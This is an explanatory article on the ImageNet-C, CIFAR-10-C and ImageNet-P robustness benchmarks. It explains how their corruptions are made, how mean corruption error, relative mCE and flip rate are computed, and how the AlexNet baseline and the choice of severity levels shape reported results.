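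Corruption types differ widely in how much they raise AlexNet's error. Brightness raises it by 13 percentage points over the clean error, and impulse noise raises it by almost 49. Because of this spread, the mCE divides each network's errors by AlexNet's. The increases depend on the chosen settings as much as on the corruption types. If impulse noise had stopped at its present level 2, which alters 6% of the color values, its average error would have been lower. ImageNet-C alone therefore supports the claim that AlexNet makes more errors on these five strengths of noise than on these five strengths of blur, but not the broader claim that networks handle noise worse than blur.

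### Extra types for tuning, and the rule on training

Four extra corruption types, one for each family, let researchers choose between versions of a network during development without using the test corruptions. If they chose by ImageNet-C score instead, they would gradually fit the network to the test.

Speckle noise adds random numbers that are larger where the picture is brighter. Gaussian blur takes a weighted average of nearby pixels, which is also a step in glass blur. Spatter imitates translucent rainwater on a lens at levels 1 to 3 and opaque brown mud at levels 4 and 5. Saturation removes most of the color at levels 1 and 2 and exaggerates it at levels 3 to 5.

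AlexNet's average errors on the four extra corruptions are 84.5%, 78.7%, 71.8% and 65.8%, well within the range of the main 15. Some of the four are very similar to test corruptions. Speckle noise, like shot noise, is stronger in bright areas, and Gaussian blur looks a lot like defocus blur. This similarity makes them good predictors of the test score, but it also means that tuning a network on them partly prepares it for the test.

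In the 2018 version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich offered the extra corruption types for both training and tuning. In the 2019 version, they offered them only for validation, but softened the ban on training with the test corruptions. The images appear to have stayed the same, since both versions report identical corruption scores for the same seven networks. The second test in the 2018 version was Icons-50, which measures whether a classifier recognizes familiar objects in new drawing styles. ImageNet-P later replaced it.

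Hendrycks and Dietterich want networks to cope with new corruptions as easily as people cope with an unfamiliar Instagram filter, so networks should not train on the test corruptions. Researchers can break this rule without noticing. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAugment, a widely used set of image alterations. They learned afterward that its CIFAR-10 settings change brightness and contrast in ways that amount to training on two of the test corruptions. They warned readers not to compare the results with other published ones, and used them only to compare their own two networks, which had both trained on the same alterations.

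Other cases are deliberate and open. *A simple way to make neural networks robust* compares networks on ImageNet-C, including one trained on images with Gaussian noise, which is one of the benchmark's 15 corruption types. The 2018 rule would have excluded that network, but the 2019 rule allows it if the researchers say how they trained it. Readers can then check the results on the 12 types outside the noise family to see whether the training helped there too.

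### CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C

Testing a network on 3.75 million images takes a lot of computing time, so Hendrycks and Dietterich made smaller versions too. CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which are 32 pixels wide. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 classes and 64-pixel images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a version of ImageNet-C with 64-pixel images and one with larger images for the Inception family of networks, and later added CIFAR-100-C.

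The small editions use weaker settings because the ImageNet settings are too strong for such small pictures. At level 5, defocus blur averages over a disk 21 pixels across, which is less than a tenth of the width of a 224-pixel image but two-thirds of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. JPEG compression has a similar problem because its blocks are always 8 pixels wide. A 224-pixel image contains 784 blocks and a 32-pixel image only 16, so coarse rounding in one block of the smaller image can spoil a whole wheel or a frog's head. The table gives levels 1 and 5 from YAMLE's code.

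| Setting | ImageNet-C | Tiny ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | 0.08 to 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Defocus blur: radius in pixels | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Contrast: share that remains | 40% to 5% | 40% to 5% | 75% to 15% |
| JPEG: quality setting | 25 to 7 | 65 to 25 | 80 to 40 |

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. Image size doesn't explain every difference between the two benchmarks. The contrast setting isn't measured in pixels, and Tiny ImageNet-C keeps the ImageNet values for it, yet CIFAR-10-C uses much milder ones. Level 5 is therefore quite a different test of a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C.

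Some corruption types also work differently on images this small. At levels 1 to 3 of defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C, the disk has a radius below 1 pixel, so it contains only its center pixel and blurs nothing. All the blur comes from a small smoothing step meant to soften the disk's edge, so these levels are in effect a faint Gaussian blur. At level 1 of elastic transformation, the program skews the picture but adds no local ripples.

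According to the download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each image file begins with the 10,000 test images at level 1 and ends with the same 10,000 at level 5. With the other levels in between, a file holds 50,000 images, and level 3 occupies positions 20,001 to 30,000. All corruption types share one label file. A researcher who tests only the first 10,000 images in a file will overestimate the model's robustness, because those images are the least corrupted. For ImageNet-C, TorchUncertainty's source code lists five archives, one for each corruption family and one for the extra types.

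### Saved images and regenerated ones

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which saves disk space but adds a second corruption to every image. Images in the Gaussian noise folder are also slightly compressed, and those in the JPEG folder have been compressed twice. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its array files store exact pixel values.

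Many researchers skip the large download and corrupt ordinary ImageNet images in memory during the test. The small PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, for example, takes a 224-pixel image and returns a corrupted one. This avoids the extra compression in the downloaded images. Compression can smooth away some fine grain and add faint block edges, so avoiding it could help some networks and hurt others.

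The original code's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly recommend using the saved files so that every test uses the same images. Regenerated images would vary partly because nine of the 15 corruption types use random numbers: the three noise types, glass blur, motion blur, snow, frost, fog and elastic transformation. This variation should barely change the average over 50,000 images, but differences between programs are a more serious concern.

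The *imagecorruptions* package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, extends the original functions to images of any shape and replaces the motion blur with a new version. YAMLE's programmers also rewrote motion blur. Their function fills the middle column of its filter, so the streaks run within 45 degrees of vertical, although a comment in the code describes the filter as horizontal. They sped up glass blur by making all the swaps in a pass at once. The older loop, which they left in the file as a comment, goes pixel by pixel, so one swap can move a pixel and the next can move it further. YAMLE's fog function accepts only image widths that are powers of two, and its frost function stops with an error above 64 pixels, so neither works on a standard 224-pixel image.

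TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, regenerates ImageNet-C from the original photographs with fixed random numbers, so everyone who uses the same version should get the same images. Version 3.1.0 corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the way the files are encoded, so two papers that both used TensorFlow's ImageNet-C may have tested on different images. For CIFAR-10-C, TensorFlow supplies the original corrupted images, so results should match those from the original download.

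Fischer and Alemi note that research groups have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C, and they say which group's images and AlexNet errors they used. The public leaderboard in the original instructions shows how much baselines can differ between groups. It lists a training method by Lopes and colleagues with an mCE of 74.3, just below 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But Lopes and colleagues measured 80.6 for their own ordinary ResNet-50, which makes the gain 6.3 points instead of 2.4. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the higher baseline came from the test images or from how they trained the network. Comparing a new method with a baseline tested in the same way is much safer than comparing it with a number from another paper.

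### Which types, images and levels researchers test

AlexNet's average error is 78.9% on the main 15 corruption types and 78.1% on all 19, so the choice between them hardly matters for that network. If designers used the four extra types to tune a network, its average over all 19 may look better than it should because it includes those types.

Researchers also save time by testing on a sample. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 networks on all 19 types, using 100,000 images drawn at random from the 950,000 at each level. A sample of that size gives an overall figure with a typical random error below 0.2 percentage points, but it includes only about 5,000 images per type, so small differences on a single corruption are less reliable. *SwordBench* saves time by testing on only 10 of the 1,000 classes and concentrating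 on the most damaging corruptions, so its results don't describe the suite as a whole.

The choice of levels also has a large effect on the result. Zimmerli and colleagues report the share of images that a network classified correctly when clean but incorrectly when corrupted. For EVA02-L-14, a large network trained on captioned web images, that share rises from 5.4% at level 1 to 29.6% at level 5. The average is 15.4% over all five levels and about 12% without level 5. A paper could reasonably report 12%, 15% or 30% as this network's failure rate on ImageNet-C.

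*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* uses only level 5, as did earlier studies of networks that adjust themselves during a test. Severe corruption suits these studies because a network can regain little accuracy if it has lost little. But if snow completely covers an object, adjusting the network can't recover the hidden image content.

Some level 5 images may therefore be impossible for any network to classify, so the highest accuracy a method can reach is unknown. Comparing two methods on the same images is still fair, but the distance from 100% is a poor guide to how much room for improvement remains. But a test without level 5 can miss the conditions in which networks differ most. In the results of Zimmerli and colleagues, EVA02-L-14 and a network of the same size trained on a different web collection are 5 percentage points apart at level 1 and 22 apart at level 5. Reporting a result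 for each level would let readers compare methods with or without level 5, but it would give them five numbers to read instead of one.

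## Mean corruption error and the choice of AlexNet as baseline

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each of the 15 corruption types at each of the five severity levels. The mean corruption error (mCE) reduces them to one number by dividing the classifier's errors by AlexNet's, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Because of this division, ResNet-50 scores 76.7 even though it misclassifies only about 61% of the corrupted images.

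### From 75 error rates to one score

Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of classifier *f* on corruption type *c* at severity level *s*. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five levels and divide the sum by AlexNet's sum for the same type. The result is the corruption error (CE):

$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors:

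$$\text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\text{CE}^f_c$$

Both scores usually appear as percentages. ResNet-50's CE on JPEG compression is 77, which means it makes 77% as many errors as AlexNet on those images. AlexNet's average error there is 60.7%, so ResNet-50's must be about 46.7%.

Because the formula adds up the error rates across severity levels before dividing by AlexNet's total, one percentage point of error on JPEG images counts the same at level 1 as at level 5. Dividing at each level first would give more weight to the mild levels, where AlexNet makes fewer errors.

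Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption type by AlexNet's to adjust for how hard that type is. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 32% of brightened images and 74% of glass-blurred ones, but glass blur is harder for AlexNet too. ResNet-50's corruption errors are 57 for brightness and 89 for glass blur, so it improved on AlexNet much more on brightness.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" adds that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong. With such a baseline, each corruption error (CE) would equal the network's average error rate on that corruption type, and the mean corruption error (mCE) would be a plain average of error rates. Any baseline puts the scores on a common scale, but the choice of baseline also determines how much each corruption type counts, and that can change which of two networks scores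 better.

### How much each corruption type counts

AlexNet's errors are fixed numbers, which *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists to six decimal places. If $A_c$ is AlexNet's average error on type *c* and $E_c$ is the tested network's, then

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{A_c}\,E_c$$

Mean corruption error is a weighted average of a network's errors on different types of corruption. The weight of each type is 1 divided by AlexNet's error on it, so the types on which AlexNet had the lowest error count most.

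| Corruption type | AlexNet's average error | Drop in CE for 5 points less error | Highest possible CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 8.8 | 177 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 8.2 | 165 |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 6.1 | 121 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 5.4 | 108 |

A percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE about 1.6 times as much as a percentage point on impulse noise. The three noise types together have 17% of the total weight, instead of the 20% they would have in a plain average, and the four digital types have 30% instead of 27%. A network that gets everything wrong would have an mCE of about 129, the highest possible.

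There is a reasonable case for these weights. Cutting brightness errors from 56% to 28% and cutting impulse noise errors from 92% to 46% both halve the number of mistakes, and the CE gives them equal credit. But someone who expects equal numbers of noisy and brightened pictures, and wants as few mistakes as possible, should prefer the second improvement, because it prevents 46 mistakes per 100 pictures rather than 28. The weights also depend on the hand-set severity levels, since a stronger brightness setting would have lowered the weight for brightness.

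A second imbalance comes from similarities between corruption types. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) found that average robustness on ImageNet-C follows robustness to blur more closely than it follows robustness to brightness, even though brightness has the largest weight of any single type.

Two invented networks show how the weights can reverse a ranking. To keep the arithmetic short, the benchmark here has only two corruption types.

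| | Error on impulse noise | Error on brightness | Plain average error | CE on impulse noise | CE on brightness | Average CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 65.0 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Network B | 70% | 32% | 51% | 75.8 | 56.6 | 66.2 |

Network A makes fewer mistakes overall, but network B has the better normalized score because each point of its 8-point lead on brightness counts for more than each point of A's 10-point lead on noise.

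Mean corruption error (mCE) and plain average error can rank two networks in opposite orders only when the networks are close overall and have different strengths. The seven networks for which Hendrycks and Dietterich list full results have the same order under both measures. A reversal is more likely when a paper claims an improvement of a point or less, especially if its method helps with one family of corruptions and hurts another.

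### What another baseline would change

B wins if the baseline model's brightness error is less than 80% of its impulse noise error, and A wins if it is more. AlexNet's brightness error is 61% of its impulse noise error, so B wins. For the imaginary baseline that gets everything wrong, the figure is 100%, so A wins, as it does on the plain average.

Replacing AlexNet with a newer network wouldn't make the weights more even. With ResNet-50 as the baseline, a percentage point of error on brightness would count about 2.4 times as much as one on impulse noise, because ResNet-50 beats AlexNet by far more on brightness than on noise. A baseline that is nearly perfect on one corruption type would let that type dominate the average.

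Computer engineers met the same difficulty in the 1980s when they compared machines by running time. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) gives an example with two programs. Computer A takes 1 second on the first program and 1,000 seconds on the second, while computer B takes 10 seconds and 100 seconds. Relative to A, B takes 10 times as long on the first program and 0.1 times as long on the second, which averages 5.05. Relative to B, A also averages 5.05, so each computer looks about five times slower than the other when the other is the reference. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, works through a case with the same ratio and points out that the two conclusions can't both be correct.

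The choice of baseline can change which network scores worse. Suppose one network misclassifies 60% of noisy images and 30% of brightened ones, while another misclassifies 30% of noisy images and 60% of brightened ones. With the first as baseline, the second has corruption errors of 50 and 200, an average of 125, compared with 100 for the baseline. With the second as baseline, the first averages 125 instead, even though both networks have the same average error rate of 45%.

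Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommend the geometric mean for normalized results. To compute it for *n* corruption types, one multiplies the *n* ratios and takes the *n*th root. The baseline then separates from the tested network:

$$\left(\prod_{c=1}^{n}\frac{E_c}{A_c}\right)^{1/n}=\frac{\left(\prod_{c} E_c\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_{c} A_c\right)^{1/n}}$$

When the ratios of a network's error to the baseline's error are combined with a geometric mean, the denominator of the score is the baseline's geometric mean error, which is the same for every network tested. Changing the baseline would therefore rescale all the scores by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. For example, networks A and B have geometric mean errors of 49.0% and 47.3%, so B's score is 3.4% lower whatever the baseline. An arithmetic mean adds ratios that have different denominators,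 so changing the baseline doesn't generally rescale all the scores equally and can change the ranking.

Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". It gives his two computers the same score, though one takes 1,001 seconds to run both programs and the other only 110. He advised adding up the times first, then dividing by the reference machine's total.

For corruption benchmarks, Smith's objection seems right whenever the number of mistakes is what matters. In a geometric mean of two corruption types, lowering brightness error from 2% to 1% offsets a rise in noise error from 40% to 80%. With 10,000 pictures of each type, that means 100 fewer mistakes on brightness and 4,000 more on noise. A network with no errors on one type would get a perfect overall score, however many it made on the other. Following Smith's advice means averaging the error rates and then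 dividing by AlexNet's average, which gives the same ranking as the plain average. If one corruption is more common in the intended use, its error should get a larger weight in the average.

For ResNet-50, the method of averaging makes little difference. The published mCE is 76.7, the geometric mean of its corruption errors is about 76.5, and dividing its average error by AlexNet's gives about 77.3. By all three measures, ResNet-50 makes roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on these images.

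### Relative mCE and the missing brackets

Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the loss of accuracy separately with the relative mCE. For each corruption type, they compare how far the tested network's error and AlexNet's error rise above their clean errors:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

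The relative mCE is the average of these 15 ratios. AlexNet again scores 100, and a lower score means a smaller loss.

The brackets matter. Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without them, in both the 2018 and the 2019 version, so a reader could add up all five error rates and then subtract the clean error only once. ResNet-50's published score on JPEG compression shows which reading they used. Its average error there is about 46.7% and its clean error is 23.9%. AlexNet's figures are 60.7% and 43.5%. Subtracting the clean error at every level gives

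$$\frac{46.7-23.9}{60.7-43.5}=\frac{22.8}{17.2}\approx 1.33$$

or about 133, which matches the published 132 apart from rounding. Subtracting it once gives

$$\frac{5\times 46.7-23.9}{5\times 60.7-43.5}=\frac{209.6}{260.0}\approx 0.81$$

or 81. The mistake would be serious, because over all 15 types the literal reading gives ResNet-50 a relative mCE of about 80 instead of the published 105.0. It would make a network that loses slightly more than AlexNet look as if it lost much less.

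Later papers often write the formula unambiguously. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) both put the subtraction inside the sum. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) averages the difference over the levels, which is equivalent.

### Small denominators

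Subtracting the clean error makes the weights much less even. AlexNet's error rises by 48.8 points under impulse noise, but by only 17.2 points under JPEG compression and 13.0 under brightness changes. A point of extra error on brightness therefore counts 3.8 times as much as a point on impulse noise, compared with 1.6 times in the ordinary mCE.

The error of SqueezeNet, a network designed to have very few parameters, rises by about 40 points under JPEG compression and about 42 under low contrast. Yet its relative corruption error is 229 for JPEG and 100 for contrast, because AlexNet's error also rises by 42 points under low contrast but by only 17 under JPEG. SqueezeNet is in fact weaker on JPEG images, since it misclassifies about 81% of them while AlexNet misclassifies 61%. But JPEG alone accounts for almost half of the difference between SqueezeNet's relative mCE of 117.9 and AlexNet's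 100. Without JPEG, SqueezeNet's relative mCE would be about 110.

The problem gets worse as the baseline's loss approaches zero. If the baseline lost 1 point to a mild corruption and another network lost 3, the second network would score 300 on that type, and small random variations in either test could change that score a lot. If the baseline lost nothing, the score would be undefined. Comparing average losses across all 15 types avoids this. ResNet-50 loses about 37.1 points on average and AlexNet 35.4, a ratio of 105%, which is almost exactly the published relative mCE, so small denominators can't explain why ResNet-50 scores above 100.

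### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

The best-known result of the 2019 paper comes from comparing the two scores. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from this contrast that robustness in itself had barely changed.

The table lists all seven networks. The average errors and the shares of accuracy kept are approximate because they are calculated from the published corruption errors and AlexNet's error rates. The share kept is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. "BN" stands for batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier.

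| Network | Clean error | Average error under corruption | mCE | Relative mCE | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 78.9% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 82.1% | 104.4 | 117.9 | 31% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 73.8% | 93.5 | 123.3 | 38% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 70.2% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 41% |
| VGG-19 with BN | 25.8% | 64.5% | 81.6 | 111.1 | 48% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 66.9% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 47% |
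| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 61.0% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 51% |

The mCE supports the practical conclusion that ResNet-50 is the better classifier on ImageNet-C's images. It doesn't show why, because better recognition in general also lowers the mCE. For example, when Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged ResNet-50's predictions over ten crops of each image, its mCE improved, but no more than its clean accuracy did.

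The relative mCE supports the narrower claim that ResNet-50 loses slightly more percentage points than AlexNet. The conclusion that "robustness barely changed" assumes that points lost are the right measure of robustness, which is debatable because a network that starts with higher accuracy has more to lose. Suppose frost completely hid the object in half of the test pictures and left the other half untouched. AlexNet's accuracy would fall from 56.5% to about 28%, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 38%. ResNet-50 would lose 38 points against AlexNet's 28 and get a relative CE of 135, although the frost would have added errors only on pictures that nobody could classify.

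AlexNet keeps 37% of its clean accuracy under corruption and ResNet-50 keeps 51%, so by this measure robustness improved considerably between 2012 and 2015. Hendrycks and Dietterich are right that the loss in percentage points had hardly changed, but their data don't show that robustness had stayed the same by every reasonable measure.

Their results for other networks also show that the two scores can fall together. DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the output of earlier layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8). Better recognition of clean pictures can't explain these lower scores, so they are stronger evidence of greater robustness than a lower mCE alone. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 that splits its layers into parallel paths, improves on ResNet-50 in all three measures, with a clean error of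 22.9%, an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6.

Orhan found a larger gain from more training data. He compared a bigger ResNeXt network trained only on ImageNet with a copy that had first trained on about a billion Instagram images.

| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.7% | 66.6 | 91.1 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 17.8% | 51.7 | 65.6 |

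The largest network in his comparison, also trained on Instagram images, reached an mCE of 45.7 and a relative mCE of 61.8. The contrast between 76.7 and 105.0 therefore applies to networks from AlexNet to ResNet-50, not to accurate networks in general. Neither score measures how much of the later gain came from blurred or compressed images in the Instagram data.

Comparing networks with the same clean error removes much of the disagreement between mCE and relative mCE. DenseNet-161, for example, has the same clean error as ResNeXt-50 but a lower mCE (66.4) and relative mCE (84.6). Researchers later extended this comparison to networks with different clean accuracies, calling it effective robustness.

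### Plain averages and the share of accuracy kept

A plain average of errors or accuracies needs no baseline and directly shows how many images the network got wrong, but differences on hard corruptions can dominate it. If noise error varies by 40 points across networks and brightness error by only 5, noise will largely decide the ranking.

Fischer and Alemi report that one of their ResNet-50 networks has an average error of 61.5% on ImageNet-C and an mCE of 77.7. Multiplying the mCE by AlexNet's average error, 0.79, gives a rough estimate of the network's average error, in this case 61.4%. The estimate is less reliable for a network whose strengths differ a lot from AlexNet's.

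Dividing accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy, as in the last column of the table of seven networks, is another way to measure the loss without a baseline. It divides the accuracy on every corruption type by the same clean accuracy, so it avoids the small denominators of the relative mCE. But this ratio too can get worse when a network improves. If ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 76% to 80% and its accuracy on corrupted images stayed at 39%, the ratio would drop from 51% to 49%. Like the loss in points, it can only be interpreted alongside the accuracies themselves.

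### CIFAR-10-C and the several meanings of mCE

Papers usually report the plain average error on CIFAR-10-C. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) averages unnormalized errors for CIFAR-10-C and errors divided by AlexNet's for ImageNet-C, and calls both averages mCE. Its CIFAR-10 formula also sums the errors over the five severity levels without dividing by five, so taken literally it could give values up to 500%.

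Other researchers normalize CIFAR-10-C results with different baselines. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses a conventionally trained WideResNet, which has fewer but wider layers than ResNet-50. Fischer and Alemi adopt the same baseline and report an mCE of 52.0 for one of their CIFAR-10 networks, meaning it made about half as many errors as the WideResNet. Without normalization, the same score would mean that the network got 52% of the images wrong. *PDE+* (2023) uses ResNet-18 as its baseline and reports mCE, relative mCE and average accuracy separately.

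### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

Some new benchmarks keep the formula but replace AlexNet. *uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, 2026) tests networks on handwritten Tamil characters with ten types of corruption. Its baseline is VGG16-BN, which scores 1, whereas AlexNet scores 100 on ImageNet-C. The best network, ConvNeXt, scores 0.75, and the worst, MnasNet, scores 1.85. A score of 1.85 is possible only because VGG16-BN makes far fewer errors on these characters than AlexNet does on ImageNet-C, where the highest possible score is equivalent to 1.29.

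*From Code to Field* (2025) tests networks that diagnose disease in mango leaves and reports both mCE and relative mCE, with ResNet-101 as the baseline. The Xception network has a lower mCE than the ResNets, but its relative corruption errors exceed 130 on several kinds of noise, a weakness that mCE alone does not show.

Many papers report ordinary accuracy. *Mint* (2025), which adapts image-and-text networks during testing, lists accuracy on each of the 15 corruption types and the plain average. One network averages 70.5% on CIFAR-10-C when it receives the images one at a time, ranging from 52.3% on impulse noise to 86.4% on brightness. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) averages its CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C results over all corruption types and levels.

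Other papers leave out some severity levels. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses only level 5 and reports 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 54.8% on CIFAR-100-C for its best fixed method. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives ImageNet-C accuracy separately for levels 4 and 5, with 53.0% at level 5. These figures measure accuracy on severely corrupted images, but they can't be converted into an mCE, which needs all five levels.

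The name "mCE" still causes confusion. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) uses it for a percentage of errors, listed beside the clean error and the error at each level. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) say they follow the standard mCE protocol on CIFAR-10-C, but they name no baseline and report error rates averaged over the levels. For their own method, these range from 24.0% on brightness to 55.1% on impulse noise.

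*CORE-STACK+* (2026) averages over 19 corruption types instead of 15 and measures the loss from corruption by subtracting clean error from mCE. This works only if its mCE is a plain error rate, because subtracting clean error from an mCE normalized by AlexNet would mix units. With the normalized mCE, ResNet-50 would get 76.7 − 23.9 = 52.8 and AlexNet 100 − 43.5 = 56.5, so ResNet-50 would wrongly seem to lose less.

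If a table lists a baseline network at exactly 100, or 1, its scores are almost certainly normalized. If it has no such row, readers have to look for the formula. When a paper gives the clean error and the average error on each corruption type, readers can calculate the plain average, the share of accuracy kept under corruption and, with AlexNet's published errors, both versions of the mCE. They can't calculate any of the other measures exactly from an mCE alone.

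## ImageNet-P and the flip rate

The mCE reflects a classifier's errors on corrupted images, but not whether its prediction stays the same when an image changes slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second suite, ImageNet-P, to measure this stability. It consists of short sequences of nearly identical frames, and the main score measures how often the classifier's top prediction changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that erratic predictions undermine users' trust. Unstable predictions can also disrupt programs that use a network to adjust an image step by step, such as those that make a photograph look like a painting.

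### Ten sequences from every photograph

ImageNet-P has ten perturbation types: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt (a slight turn in three dimensions) and scale. Each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images has one sequence of more than 30 frames per type, for a total of over 15 million frames, about four times the number of images in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich used only ten types to limit testing time.

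For eight of the types, the program makes each frame by slightly changing the one before. In a translation sequence, for example, the photograph slides from right to left one pixel at a time. The steps are small enough that even the last frame is a good picture.

The two noise types work differently from the other perturbations. The first frame is the clean photograph, and each later frame adds new, faint noise to that same photograph. If each frame added noise to the previous one instead, the noise would build up, and after 30 steps its standard deviation would be about 5.5 times that of a single step.

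The sequences are MP4 video files, according to the instructions Hendrycks and Dietterich published with the data. Video compression usually discards some detail, so the frames probably also differ slightly in ways the designers did not intend. Like ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P has smaller editions and four extra perturbation types for tuning, with shear in place of saturation. The training rule is also the same, although the random cropping it allows overlaps with the translation test.

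### Two ways to count flips

A flip is a change in the top prediction between two compared frames. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, the flip probability of classifier *f* on perturbation type *p* is

$$\text{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big)$$

Here $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame *j* of sequence *i*, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. For the noise types, the comparison is with the clean first frame:

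$$\text{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_1)\big)$$

The two formulas can give very different results for the same predictions.

| Predictions for five frames | Flips between neighbors | Flips against the first frame |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cat, dog, cat, cat | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| cat, dog, dog, dog, dog | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In the first row, one odd answer counts as two flips between neighbors, one when "dog" appears and one when it disappears. In the second row, the label changes early and never changes back, which counts as one flip. The first formula therefore measures how often one small step changes the label, but it is a poor measure of how far the answer has drifted by the end of the sequence.

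For noise sequences, the official flip probability compares each noisy frame with the clean picture, because the noisy frames have no natural order and neighbors are unrelated copies. If a network labels a clean picture "cat", 10% of its noisy copies "dog" and the rest "cat", the flip probability is 10%. Comparing neighbors would give 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* gives only the formula for neighbors, so applying it to the noise sequences would give a different score from the official one.

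### Dividing by AlexNet's flips

The flip rate for each perturbation type is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of the ten flip rates and uses the same scale as the mCE. The table combines AlexNet's published values with those for an ordinary ResNet-50 from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019).

| Perturbation type | AlexNet's flip probability | ResNet-50's flip probability | ResNet-50's flip rate |
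|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65% | 14.04% | 59 |
| Shot noise | 30.06% | 17.38% | 58 |
| Motion blur | 9.30% | 6.00% | 65 |
| Zoom blur | 5.94% | 4.29% | 72 |
| Snow | 11.93% | 7.54% | 63 |
| Brightness | 4.89% | 3.03% | 62 |
| Translation | 11.01% | 4.86% | 44 |
| Rotation | 13.10% | 6.79% | 52 |
| Tilt | 7.05% | 4.01% | 57 |
| Scale | 23.53% | 11.32% | 48 |
| Average | 14.05% | 7.92% | 58.0 |

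ResNet-50's mFR of 58.0 doesn't mean that its answer changes more than half the time. It changes in about one comparison in 13.

Without the division, the two noise types and scale would dominate the average, because they cause the most flips. The division makes ResNet-50's results on the ten types much more alike, but it also makes the weight of a percentage point of flips depend heavily on the type. One point on brightness changes the mFR by 2.0, while one point on Gaussian noise changes it by 0.4. The weights for brightness and shot noise differ by a factor of six, compared with at most 1.6 between types in the mCE, so averaging ratios causes more serious problems in the mFR.

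Zhang, for example, added a small blur inside ResNet-50 where the network shrinks its internal image. With his strongest filter, flips became rarer on nine of the ten perturbation types but slightly more common on brightness. The flip rate rose by 0.12 points on brightness and fell by 1.87 points on scale, a change about 16 times as large. In the mFR, however, the rise on brightness cancels almost a third of the gain on scale.

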